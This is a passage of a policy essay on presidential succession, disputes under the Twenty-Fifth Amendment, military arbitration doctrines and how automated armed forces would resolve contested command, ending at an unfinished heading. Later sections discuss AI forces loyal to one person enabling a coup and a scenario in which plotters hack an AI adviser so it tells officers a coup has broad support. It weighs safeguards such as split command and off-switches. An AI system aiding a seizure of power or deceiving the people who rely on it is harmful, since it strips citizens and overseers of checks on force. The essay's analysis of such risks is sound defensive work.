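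Research on modern dictatorships mostly supports fixed succession rules. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that leaders with institutionalised succession rules face fewer coup attempts, because ambitious insiders do better by waiting their turn. They use instrumental variables to try to separate the effect of the rules from any effect of coup risk on who adopts them. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, finds that peaceful transitions in African autocracies are more likely where the constitution names the vice-president as successor. She argues that naming a successor deters rivals only if he has money and followers of his own.

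Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, disputes the direction of causation between succession rules and stability. He used a machine-learning model to estimate the probability of a coup for about 2,400 country-years in 103 countries, and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk was high. If secure rulers are more likely to name successors, the stability attributed to succession rules may have existed before them. Sharman also argues that naming one heir drives the other contenders to act. Robert Mugabe's promotion of his wife as his successor in Zimbabwe prompted the coup that removed him in 2017. Mexico's ruling party, by contrast, left several candidates uncertain of its choice until late in each presidential term, and had 11 peaceful handovers between 1934 and 2000.

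The strongest evidence here is on monarchs, because it covers a long record of reigns and includes states that switched succession rules. It supports having a clear heir who is willing to wait, which a list of offices doesn't guarantee.

### Assassinations

In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) study the effects of assassinating national leaders, using 298 attempts from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Whether an attempt succeeds is often luck. In 1939, for example, a bomb missed Hitler because bad weather had kept him from flying back to Berlin, so he left early to catch a train. Jones and Olken therefore compared countries whose leader was killed with countries whose leader survived an attempt.

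Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008) notes that a move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, and that the difference was still there ten years later. Killing a democratic leader produced no such change in institutions. This fits the idea that a democracy's rules supply a successor who governs in much the same system, so an assassin who wants to change the system gains little.

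But Jones and Olken did not test succession rules, and democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways. Comparing successful and failed assassination attempts cannot show whether a fixed line of succession discourages people from trying. An assassin may also have aims other than changing institutions. Under the 1947 act, killing both the president and the vice president could give the presidency to the other party without changing the constitution.

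### What a list cannot settle

A statute can fix who takes command when an office falls vacant, but someone still has to establish that it is vacant. When Malawi's president, Bingu wa Mutharika, died on 5 April 2012, the constitution named the vice-president, Joyce Banda, as his successor. She had fallen out with him, and his allies delayed announcing his death while they looked for a way to install their own candidate. Banda took the oath only on 7 April. *Constitutional provisions and executive succession*, which compares the case with presidents' deaths in Nigeria and Zambia, concludes that succession rules are necessary for a peaceful transfer but not sufficient. An automated force with Malawi's constitution in its software would have kept obeying the dead president's office for those two days.

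A line of succession is harder to apply when a president is disabled than when he dies. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, John Dickinson asked what "disability" meant and "who is to be the judge of it". The Heritage Foundation's essay on the clause says that no reply was recorded. Death empties the office permanently, but as *Presidential Succession and Disability* explains, a disabled president still holds it and may want his powers back, which is why the United States later wrote a separate procedure for disputed fitness. Officials can also forget the order of succession in a crisis. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig put himself directly after the vice-president.

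The vacancy signal is therefore the obvious target. If the software treated a long silence from the president as proof of death, anyone who could jam his communications could remove him from command. If it relied on his staff to report his death, they could conceal it or report it falsely. A safer rule would immediately let the next person on the list direct the defence against an attack, but give her full command only after two people outside the list, such as a doctor and a senior judge, had both certified the vacancy.

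The other gap is that a listed post, such as Speaker of the House, may be vacant or its holder in dispute. The House had no Speaker for three weeks in October 2023, and the member presiding in the meantime was not generally thought to be in the line of succession. When Vice President Chester Arthur succeeded the murdered James Garfield in 1881, there was neither a Speaker nor a president pro tempore, so no one was next in line. This was one reason Congress adopted a Cabinet line of succession in 1886.

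The Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* describes a worse possibility. Under a lenient reading of the quorum rule, only living members count. If an attack killed 400 of the 435 representatives, 18 of the remaining 35 would be a quorum, and ten of those 18 could elect a Speaker, who might then be president for the rest of the term. Opponents would say the ten had no power to elect a Speaker.

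Cabinet posts raise the same difficulty in a smaller way. The act doesn't make clear whether it covers an acting secretary whom the Senate confirmed only for a lower post. In August 2020 the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, concluded that Chad Wolf was not validly serving even as acting homeland security secretary. This hardly mattered for succession because he would have been last in line, but a similar dispute over the secretary of state could matter a great deal.

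South Sudan's line of succession could be disputed at the first name. Pospisil (2026) explains in *South Sudan has never had an election to hand over presidential power* that the 2011 constitution and a 2018 peace agreement apply side by side, and that the first vice-president acts as president when the office falls vacant. President Salva Kiir suspended his first vice-president, Riek Machar, in September 2025, after the government charged him with treason. If Kiir died, Machar could claim that the suspension hadn't removed him from the post, and a machine that looked up the first vice-president would return whichever name the last administrator had entered.

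A country could settle many of these questions early by keeping a public register of who holds each post and having a court hear objections while the president is alive and well. The register would close when a vacancy arose. American law already has such a cut-off for Cabinet officers but not for a Speaker, so Congress would have to extend it. That would also end most cases in which a higher-ranked official displaces an acting president. A disaster could kill everyone on the closed register, which is a good reason to include several people who live far from the capital. The court would also need to protect the register, because a plotter could change the successor by altering one entry, without changing the statute.

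## When a president's fitness is disputed: Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment

A register of officeholders would show who comes after the president, but not whether a living president is still fit to command. In the United States, Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, in force since 1967, sets out how other officials can decide whether a president is fit, even against his wishes. Nobody has ever invoked it. Gustafson (2009), in *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning*, treats the amendment as the late answer to John Dickinson's question of who should judge a president's disability. The drafters deliberately left disability undefined.

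The amendment's drafters were thinking mostly of James Garfield, who died 79 days after being shot in 1881, and Woodrow Wilson, who could not govern for months after a stroke in 1919. Neither vice-president took over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1* (2024), at least two vice-presidents held back because it was unclear whether a president who recovered could reclaim his powers.

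### The procedure and its clocks

1. The vice-president and a majority of the heads of the 15 executive departments, so at least eight of them, send a written declaration to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate that the president is "unable to discharge" his duties. The vice-president immediately becomes acting president. The president keeps his title but not his powers.
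2. The president may send the same two officers a written declaration that no inability exists.
3. The vice-president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to send a second declaration. If they don't, the president resumes his powers.
4. If they do, Congress decides. It must assemble within 48 hours if it isn't in session. It has 21 days from receiving the second declaration or, if it was out of session, from its deadline for assembling. The vice-president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each house find the president unable.

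The dispute can therefore last 25 days from the president's letter, or 27 if Congress is out of session. It ends sooner if either house votes and falls short of two-thirds. If every member votes, 146 representatives or 34 senators can restore the president.

Section 3 of the amendment covers a president who steps aside voluntarily, as George W. Bush did for colonoscopies in 2002 and 2007. The president gets his powers back as soon as he sends a letter declaring that he has recovered. The same letter has a different effect if he lost his powers under Section 4.

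### Who commands during the four days

Under Section 4, the president "shall resume" his powers after he declares in writing that he is able to serve, "unless" the other side objects within four days. The text does not specify who holds the powers in the meantime. On one reading, the president takes them back when he sends the letter and may lose them again if the other side objects. On the other, the vice-president keeps them until four days have passed without an objection.

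Brian Kalt, a law professor at Michigan State University who wrote a book on Section 4, holds that the vice-president keeps power during a waiting period after the president sends a letter declaring himself fit. He concedes, in a passage quoted by Hot Air (2018), that the text is ambiguous and that commentators have often read it the other way. A 2018 Congressional Research Service report contains both readings. Its summary states that the president resumes office on sending the letter, subject to challenge, but its main text states that the language "arguably prescribes a waiting period".

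Kalt's reading fits the rest of the clause much better. If Congress sides with the vice-president, he "shall continue" as acting president, and "continue" would be an odd word if he had lost the role three weeks earlier. The vice-president also "shall immediately assume" power after the first declaration. The clause has no such wording for the second, presumably because he would still have power.

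The drafting history also supports this reading. John Feerick, a law professor who helped draft the amendment, writes in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment—Section 4* that the president would remain out of power during the four days. The Senate had wanted that period to last seven days and the House two. The House had also wanted to give Congress ten days to decide, while the Senate had wanted no limit. A conference committee under Senator Birch Bayh, the amendment's main author, settled on four days for the first period and 21 for Congress. Keeping the first period short protects a president mainly if he is out of power while it runs.

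An earlier draft apparently let the vice-president challenge a president's return under Section 3 as well. According to Joel Goldstein, in the White House Transition Project's *Planning for Presidential Continuity* (2020), Congress removed that check because presidents might never step aside voluntarily if they could not be sure of resuming office. The drafters thus chose to allow an immediate return only under Section 3.

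The contrary reading would also make the clause nearly useless against a president who fights back, because he would have four days in office to dismiss the secretaries before they could object. But Goldstein, in *Talking Trump and the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, warns that politicians could use mistaken readings to frustrate a proper use of Section 4, and a president who wanted command back on the first day could quote many of them.

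### Stopping the declaration before it starts

A president who suspects Cabinet members of planning to declare him unfit can fire them first. Senator Robert Kennedy raised this problem in the 1960s, recalling that Wilson had fired his secretary of state for calling Cabinet meetings while Wilson was ill.

Whether a president can block the process by dismissing cabinet secretaries depends partly on whether acting secretaries, who fill vacant posts temporarily, count towards the majority. Kennedy assumed that they would, as did the House committee that reported on the amendment. Most scholars agree, though they think it a close question. *Principal Officers and the Function of Section 4 of the 25th Amendment* argues that they should not count, because an out-of-control president could use them to block the process.

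Whether acting secretaries count can make a large difference to how many secretaries a president must dismiss to block a declaration. If the Cabinet is split nine to six in favour of a declaration and acting secretaries count, a president who can install loyal replacements needs to dismiss only two secretaries, which leaves seven of 15 against him. If acting secretaries don't count, and the majority is of those still in post, he has to dismiss three. With a split of twelve to three, he needs five dismissals under the first rule and nine under the second. But if the majority must be of all 15 posts, filled or not, excluding acting secretaries doesn't increase the number he has to dismiss. Goldstein wants government lawyers to settle in advance whether acting secretaries count.

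Nobody can use Section 4 without the vice-president's signature, however many Cabinet secretaries agree, so it is unavailable when the vice-presidency is vacant or the vice-president is also incapacitated. Some scholars have proposed that Congress let the next person in the line of succession act with the Cabinet in those cases.

Congress may also create "such other body" by law to act in place of the Cabinet, but it never has. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, introduced bills to do so in 2017, in 2020 and on 14 April 2026, the last of them days after President Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran met his demands. According to Cervantes's *Democrats float 25th Amendment commission for Trump*, the 2026 bill had 50 Democratic co-sponsors and would create a 17-member commission. Party leaders would choose 16 former officials and doctors, who would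 pick a chair. The commission could displace the president only if the vice-president agreed.

Rep. Jamie Raskin's bill to create a commission on presidential capacity had little chance in a Republican Congress, and a president could veto it. It also revives an old ambiguity about whether such a body would replace the Cabinet or share its power. *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, from Raskin's office, describes a vice-president who could act with either the Cabinet or the commission. But after other senators worried about two bodies with the same power, Senator Bayh told the Senate that a new body would replace the Cabinet. If both had the power, the Cabinet could let the four days for contesting a president's return pass while the commission objected, and the armed forces would need to know which body's decision counted.

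A commission would solve the problem of dismissals, since the president couldn't fire its members. But congressional leaders would appoint most or all of them, and some scholars doubt that the Constitution lets outsiders judge the president's fitness. On Kalt's reading, the vice-president, as acting president, would presumably hold the veto power during a dispute. Bare majorities in Congress could then create a friendly commission, and the vice-president could sign the bill.

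### Contradictory letters on the first day

Suppose that at 09:00 the vice-president and eight cabinet secretaries send congressional leaders a declaration that the president is unable to discharge his duties. At 11:00 the president sends them his own declaration that he is able. Five minutes later he orders the automated units around Washington to arrest the nine as plotters, while the vice-president orders the same units back to base.

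Before it can apply either reading, the force has to authenticate:

- the vice-president's signature;
- who headed each of the 15 departments at 09:00, and the signatures of at least eight of them;
- whether the president had dismissed any of the eight before they signed;
- whether both letters went to the Speaker and the president pro tempore, and when;
- whether the president lost his powers under Section 3 or Section 4;
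- whether the president wrote the reply himself, and freely.

The dismissals are probably the easiest item to fake, because a president could backdate a letter at noon. The force could ignore any dismissal that was not in the public register at 09:00.

Goldstein, relying on a 1981 Justice Department memorandum, holds that a declaration takes effect when it is sent. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 report suggests that the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate must receive it. The amendment's text favours Goldstein, since it uses "receipt" only for Congress's 21-day deadline. If receipt were necessary, anyone who could cut off the Speaker's office could delay the transfer of power. The 2018 report also suggests an official acknowledgement, which would be useful evidence, but if a force waited for one, the Speaker could delay the transfer by withholding it.

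The two readings then give these instructions:

| Time since the president's letter | If the vice-president keeps power | If the president returns at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day | Return to base | Arrest the nine |
| Day 4, no second declaration | Switch to the president | Keep obeying the president |
| Second declaration within four days | Keep obeying the vice-president | Probably switch back to the vice-president |
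| Day 25, no two-thirds vote | Switch to the president | Switch to the president |
| Two-thirds of both houses by day 25 | Keep obeying the vice-president | Keep obeying the vice-president |

If the president regains his powers at once and the force carries out the arrests, no second declaration comes, and he keeps them when the four-day deadline passes. The choice of reading could therefore decide the dispute. The Supreme Court has never ruled on which reading is correct, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) suggests that the Court might leave the meaning of inability to the president, the Cabinet and Congress. Unless Congress stepped in, the Pentagon would pick a reading when it wrote the software, on the advice of lawyers who answer to the president.

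The president also regains power by default if either of two deadlines passes without action. On day four, the force needs confirmation that nobody has objected, but a letter that was never sent looks the same as one that was blocked. The signatories can reduce this risk by objecting within the hour. They can do little about the second deadline, day 25, when the president returns to power even if Congress didn't vote because it couldn't meet.

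On Kalt's reading, the vice-president commands the forces that could keep Congress from meeting, but he needs Congress to vote. The threshold is two-thirds of the members present and voting, so he would be tempted to keep only the president's supporters away. If 260 representatives support him and 175 support the president, he has 60% and loses. If his automated forces kept 45 of the president's supporters away, he would have 260 of 390, exactly two-thirds. In a Senate split 60 to 40, he would need to keep out ten. A ban on detaining legislators would have to bind an acting president as firmly as an elected one, and it should also protect the officials who sign the declaration of the president's inability.

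The dispute may continue after day 25. *Other Questions*, a chapter of Kalt's book, notes that the president may repeatedly declare himself recovered, and that the vice-president and Cabinet may repeat their declaration too. Bayh expected Congress to disapprove of a president who kept appealing. But if an automated force restored the president to command each time he declared himself recovered, losing in Congress wouldn't matter much, because he could regain command with another declaration.

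### Whom the clause favours

The drafters feared that a vice-president and Cabinet would use the clause to remove a president they disliked. They therefore required action by people the president had chosen, and a larger vote in the House than impeachment needs. Kalt (2019), in *What the 25th Amendment Is Really For*, considers the reluctance of the vice-president and Cabinet useful because it keeps them from trying in all but the most serious cases. Corruption and lawlessness were matters for impeachment, so an order that a court had declared void would not normally count as inability.

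This protection comes late in the procedure. For up to 25 days after the president protests, command rests with a vice-president who needed only eight other signatures to take it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* (2024) notes that the drafters knew the clause would depend on the officials' good faith. The drafters could also count on generals who would hesitate to act against a president who looked well on television, but an automated force would comply once it had checked the nine signatures.

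Section 4's quick first step is still right for military command. Bayh gave the example of a president unconscious for 30 minutes while missiles were in the air, but the nine people who must sign may not manage it in that time. When Ronald Reagan was in surgery after the 1981 shooting, his aides at the hospital decided against a transfer of power. Goldstein now thinks officials should use Section 4 routinely whenever a president is unconscious and has not stepped aside. Enrolling the secretaries' signing keys in advance would make routine use much easier.

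The presumption that later returns the president to power makes more sense for his office than for his control of weapons. People can undo or live with most of what an impaired president does in a month, such as a veto or an appointment, but nobody can recall a missile strike. Kalt discusses a president who orders a capricious nuclear attack and whom he calls "all too able". He thinks stretching the clause to stop such a president might be morally justified but would set a dangerous precedent.

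Staff already manage some doubts about a president's fitness informally. According to Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), aides reportedly kept President Trump out of the live discussions during the rescue of a downed pilot in Iran in April 2026 and updated him at intervals, because they thought his reactions would not help. Those aides were unelected and may have judged wrongly, but they could not have limited his involvement this way if an automated force had taken orders directly from him.

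A better arrangement would limit the acting president's powers while the dispute lasts. Whoever held the role could defend the country against attack and continue operations already under way, but new strikes abroad and any domestic deployment would need a second signature, perhaps from a senior member of the other party in Congress. A statute requiring this might be unconstitutional, because it would give someone else a veto over the commander-in-chief. A president could instead adopt the rule voluntarily while healthy, as part of the White House's contingency plan for his incapacity, and ask the vice-president to agree to it. An acting president could still revoke it immediately, unless it was enforced by software that he could not change on his order alone.

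## The armed forces as arbiter, and what automation removes

In Moscow, Caracas and Lima, the winner was the claimant whom the commanders accepted. Some politicians and officers want to make this official and let the armed forces step in whenever the branches of government conflict. This claimed right is usually called the moderating power.

### From an emperor to an army

The role of arbiter was first meant for monarchs. Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-French political writer of the early nineteenth century, thought a constitutional monarch should hold a neutral power, separate from the executive, and use it to keep the other powers in balance. (Schmitt later borrowed the idea for the German president.) Brazil's constitution of 1824 made this neutral power a fourth branch of government and gave it to the emperor. He could dissolve the Chamber of Deputies, dismiss ministers and suspend judges,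 and he answered to nobody. He also headed the executive, which Constant had wanted to keep separate from the neutral power.

The army overthrew the monarchy in 1889, and the new republic had no fourth branch. But politicians kept asking generals to do the emperor's old job. Alfred Stepan, an American political scientist, found in *The Military in Politics* (1971) that between 1945 and 1964 Brazilian politicians of all parties courted the officers and accepted that the army could remove a president in a crisis. Few politicians or officers thought the army could govern afterwards. Coups tended to succeed when civilian opinion had turned against the president and to fail otherwise.

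In Brazil in 1945, military arbitration worked much as its defenders would want. The army forced out Getúlio Vargas, the head of the Supreme Court became interim president, and voters elected a successor within weeks. In 1964 the army removed João Goulart and stayed in power for 21 years. Stepan argued that this happened because officers had come to doubt that civilians could govern and to believe that they themselves could.

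### Article 142

Article 142 of Brazil's 1988 constitution, which Congresso em Foco (2024) reproduces, puts the armed forces under the president's supreme authority. Their tasks are to defend the country, guarantee the constitutional powers and, on the initiative of any of those powers, guarantee law and order. Supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, took this to mean that a branch in conflict with another could call in the army to settle it. According to the Brazilian news site Brasil de Fato, Bolsonaro told his cabinet in April 2020 that everyone wanted to enforce Article 142. Protesters who camped outside barracks and then ransacked government buildings on 8 January 2023 also often cited the article.

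Even on that reading, the article is a bad rule for an army, because it doesn't settle what happens if the president and Congress each call in the forces against the other. A 1999 statute let the president decide on the other branches' requests. According to the Supreme Court's interim order, *ADI 6457 MC / DF* (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2020), the Democratic Labour Party challenged this in 2020, arguing that the branches are equal. The party wanted the heads of the Senate, the Chamber and the Supreme Court to have the same power to initiate a deployment as the president. That would have been fairer, but it would have let four people call out the same troops.

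In a vote that ended on 8 April 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court rejected, 11 to 0, the theory that the armed forces are a "moderating power" (Agência Brasil, *Supreme Court asserts Armed Forces do not serve as "moderating power"*, 2024). It left the president in charge of deployments but held that he can't use the forces against the other branches. Justice Flávio Dino called the theory delusional. Sá Pessoa, in *Brazil Supreme Court strikes down military intervention thesis in symbolic vote*, described the decision as largely symbolic, which is fair, since it changes nothing unless officers accept it.

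The more serious test had come earlier, after Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election. He discussed a draft decree to overturn the result with the heads of the three services. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused to take part, while prosecutors accused the navy's commander of offering his troops. Bolsonaro's plan depended on whether a few people would agree to it, and he didn't know whether they would until he asked. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

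### Turkey and Egypt

Under the disputed reading of Article 142, the army could act only if invited, but Article 35 of a 1961 Turkish law on military service had no such condition. It gave the forces the duty to protect the Turkish Republic as the constitution defined it, so the generals could decide when the republic needed protecting. The generals who seized power in September 1980 cited Article 35. They ruled for three years, and their leader, Kenan Evren, remained president until 1989.

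In July 2013 Turkey's parliament rewrote Article 35 to limit the armed forces' duty to threats from abroad and to missions that parliament approves. Part of the army still attempted a coup three years later. The change removed a legal excuse for a coup, but plotters who expect to win can change the law afterwards.

In Egypt, by contrast, voters approved an amendment to Article 200 of the constitution in April 2019 that gave the armed forces new duties, including safeguarding the constitution, democracy and the civilian character of the state. The same package of amendments extended the time in office of President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had removed an elected president in 2013. Article 200 doesn't specify who decides that democracy is in danger, what the army may do about it, or when it must stop.

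### The case for the doctrine, and the arbiter that stays

The best argument for a moderating power is that the other arbiters are branches of government, so a conflict between the branches may leave none of them neutral. An army recruits from every region, serves under governments of different parties, and can act when the legislature is locked out and the court lacks a quorum. It can also enforce its own decision, which a court can't.

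Officers have made a version of this argument for one-party states. Akwasi Afrifa, one of the officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966, wrote in the opening of his book *The Ghana Coup* that since the law allowed no opposition, the armed forces automatically became the "official opposition". He added that they had been ready to fight a civil war. Azumah quotes the passage on a Ghanaian news site.

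But the army's ability to enforce its own ruling also lets it stay in power. Officers who have removed a president have reason to fear prosecution if his allies return, and nobody else has the force to make them leave. Their account of why they acted may also be unreliable. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), the political scientist Naunihal Singh says that officers he interviewed persuaded him they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic. He later learned that some of them had started plotting years earlier.

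The armed forces can also disagree among themselves about who should hold power. When Brazil's president resigned in August 1961, the three military ministers tried to stop Vice-President Goulart from succeeding him. The army commander in the south backed Goulart, and Congress avoided a war by letting him take office with reduced powers.

Automation would remove the doctrine's best argument, that the armed forces represent the nation. If machines replaced most of the ranks, the armed forces would consist of a few generals and the people who maintain the software, who would represent the nation no better than any other small group of officials.

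### Refusing an order

A soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders is much narrower than a moderating power. It covers one soldier and one order, and refusing doesn't transfer command to anyone. In the United States, the duty is also narrower than many people assume. VanLandingham (2026), in *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs*, explains that military law requires disobedience only when an order is plainly unlawful, which in practice means an order to commit a crime, such as killing a detainee. A soldier who obeys an order that is unlawful but not criminal faces no punishment.

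Her example is a war that Congress hasn't approved. The president may have no authority to start it, but shooting enemy soldiers in it isn't murder, so the duty to disobey doesn't apply. The judge who dismissed Captain Smith's lawsuit in 2016 thought it well settled that doubts about Congress's authorisation give a soldier no right to disobey. Many orders in a command dispute would likewise require no obvious crime, such as an order to guard the residence of a president whose term has just expired.

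The question became a partisan fight on 18 November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video telling service members they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, who is still subject to military law as a retired navy captain. In February 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from punishing him.

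Even before the video, an officer unsure whether an order was lawful had less help than usual. Just Security's *The Crisis in Uniform*, published soon after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico in September 2025, notes that the administration had fired the top lawyers of the army and air force and was sending 600 military lawyers to serve as immigration judges. A president can also pardon anyone who commits a military crime on his orders. The article advises commanders to object in writing and, if necessary, resign.

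VanLandingham agrees that the lawmakers had a sound legal basis, but she mainly criticises Congress. Congress can refuse money for a war, forbid an attack on an ally or narrow the laws that presidents rely on, but it has mostly left these powers unused. By urging soldiers to resist instead, legislators put the risk of a court-martial on people with far less power than themselves. Their appeal probably won't work either, since no one in the military resisted the operation that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, although Congress hadn't authorised it. She argues that if anyone in uniform should resist such orders, it is the most senior officers, who can protest during the planning or retire.

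Maurer, in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, points out that a general who defies the president to protect citizens' constitutional rights also weakens the civilian control that the constitution requires. He proposes a safe-harbour statute that would protect officers who do this under set conditions.

VanLandingham's argument is a good reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't show that soldiers' ability to refuse orders is worthless. Automation strengthens her case, because legislators can't rely on soldiers to disobey once the Pentagon has replaced them.

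### Why plotters can't count on soldiers

Legal duties explain only part of how officers behave in a crisis. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and conducted 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination problem, in which each officer tries to join whichever side he expects the others to join. He rejects the views that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

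Suppose each of ten regimental commanders will back a plot if he expects at least five of the others to back it. If they all expect this, all ten join. If none of them does, nobody joins. Their opinions of the president are the same in both cases, and only their expectations differ. This is why plotters seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they chose, and that they wanted to protect themselves and their men by ending up on the winning side. Singh's other main case is Moscow in August 1991. The plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread claims that troops were abandoning the coup. The plotters became almost certain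 that their soldiers would disobey and called off the attack on parliament.

Orbach, a military historian, accepts the general theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology. Seven of the eight cases Singh examines closely are from Ghana. When German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive, and the coup collapsed once they learned he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied the centre of the city while senior generals wavered. Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to put down the revolt, which was over in three days.

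The Tokyo case fits Singh's theory better than Orbach allows. Every officer knew that the others revered the emperor, so his order settled what each should expect the rest to do. An arbiter that officers generally accept can do the same in a command dispute, even if it commands no troops. The Constitutional Court in Moscow did not have that acceptance in 1993, and few units acted on its ruling against Yeltsin.

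### What a plotter no longer needs

Coups depend on coordination, which makes them dangerous to attempt. A plotter can't be sure how the ten commanders will answer, and asking them in advance may expose him. Forethought argues that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be. AI forces loyal to one person would remove this check. That person wouldn't have to guess what the forces would do, and could ask AI advisers whether they were loyal enough to support a coup.

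The argument assumes that militaries widely use AI far more capable than today's. Forethought expects pressure to make military AI obey the law, so loyalty to one person isn't the default. But a plotter wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Soldiers can obstruct bad orders without openly refusing them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also counts slow compliance with such orders as a check, along with the ordinary friction of a large bureaucracy. The questions from Seoul's airspace command that held up the plotters' helicopters in December 2024 were friction of this kind, and a system that clears flights automatically would have prevented most of the delay.

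Automation would also make secrecy easier. Moving a brigade normally involves drivers, clerks and fuel depot staff, and any of them can call a journalist, as can relatives who notice that someone hasn't come home.

Soldiers also know things that their orders leave out. A conscript who grew up nearby can see that the "armed insurgents" in the square are students and shopkeepers. For this reason, governments often bring in troops from elsewhere to put down protests. A machine could receive the same information only if its sensors and instructions allowed for it, and the person giving the order might control both.

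Finally, soldiers can change sides. In February 1917 the tsar's government sent troops of the Petrograd garrison against demonstrators, but the troops mutinied and joined them, bringing their rifles. The tsar abdicated within days. An enemy might hack a machine, but the machine won't change sides out of sympathy with the people it is sent against.

### What human discretion has cost

Human soldiers have often used this discretion for bad ends. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's finding that between 1950 and 2000, 80% of the countries of sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America had at least one coup attempt. Soldiers have also massacred civilians, as American troops did at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968.

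Refusing orders often fails, too. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and his army went in. If officers mostly follow whoever they expect to win, as Singh found, their judgment does little to protect the law when an unlawful claimant looks likely to win.

An automated force that reliably obeyed the lawful commander would end mutinies and coups by officers. It might also commit fewer crimes out of fear or revenge. In a country where officers have repeatedly overthrown elected governments, the benefits could outweigh the risks. In a country where the army hasn't attempted a coup in living memory, there is much less to gain, and the main new danger comes from the leaders who command the force. The benefits also depend on machines that refuse unlawful orders, which is a separate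 technical problem. Machines loyal to one person would make it much easier for him to stage a coup, while preventing coups against him.

### How many people does the check need?

Keeping some human soldiers isn't enough to prevent a seizure of power. If 90% of an army were human and the rest were robots under the president's direct control, the robots could seize the capital overnight while the human units waited to see who was winning. A mostly automated force could be safer than this one if many independent people had to take part in any domestic operation.

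The number of people a plot needs affects the risk of leaks as well as refusals. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each person who must know about the plot independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, or 0.2% if the plotter picked them for loyalty.

| People who must know | Chance of a leak at 2% each | Chance of a leak at 0.2% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
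| 300 | over 99% | 45% |

A hundred people the plotter didn't choose are a better safeguard than 300 he chose. Five officers approving orders at headquarters would add very little protection, particularly if the president appoints them. So the people should be numerous, and they should be appointed through ordinary promotion or by someone other than the commander.

Forethought suggests several ways to keep people involved. Different officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Large groups of weapons could also be made to act together only after several people approved, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. Its strictest proposal, which it calls speculative, would allow only the human army to respond to a human insurrection at home. This would reduce military effectiveness the least,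 because the machines could still respond at full speed to an attack from abroad.

Splitting command among many officers would restore the coordination problem that Singh describes. With 200 battalion commanders, a plotter would again have to guess how many would follow him. But this arrangement would work only if each commander could stop his own machines. If headquarters could send orders directly to the weapons, or transfer them to another officer with a software update, the commanders could not prevent their use.

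Human units would also need a way to resist machines that act without approval. Forethought recommends remote off-switches that rely on simple code and not on the AI's judgment. One person with every switch could disarm the country, so each switch should cover one unit and be held by someone outside that unit's command. An older way to resist unauthorized force is to keep a separate human force that answers to a different ministry. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) found that such counterweights make coups more likely to fail, though creating a new counterweight can provoke the army into attempting a coup.

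The people in the chain of command also need their own sources of information. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on a single AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells them all that the coup already has broad support. In an ordinary coup, plotters make this claim by radio broadcast, but here each officer would hear it privately from a source he trusted. Commanders could check the claim if they could telephone one another on a line that headquarters didn't control.

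## Recognition by foreign governments as the test

An automated force could settle a command dispute by relying on recognition, which is a state's acceptance that a particular group is the government of another state. Foreign governments could still announce whom they regard as a country's president even if a plotter had jailed the judges, locked the parliament and taken over the army's headquarters.

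Foreign governments have some advantages as judges of who holds command. None of their leaders would gain the disputed office by choosing one claimant over another. A plotter can't arrest the foreign ministers of fifty countries, and bribing or threatening enough of them would be expensive and hard to hide. Governments often have to choose between rival claimants anyway, because they need to know whose ambassador to receive and whose signature binds the disputed country to a loan. They usually publish their choices, so software could check signed statements from dozens of governments.

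### Control or legitimate origin

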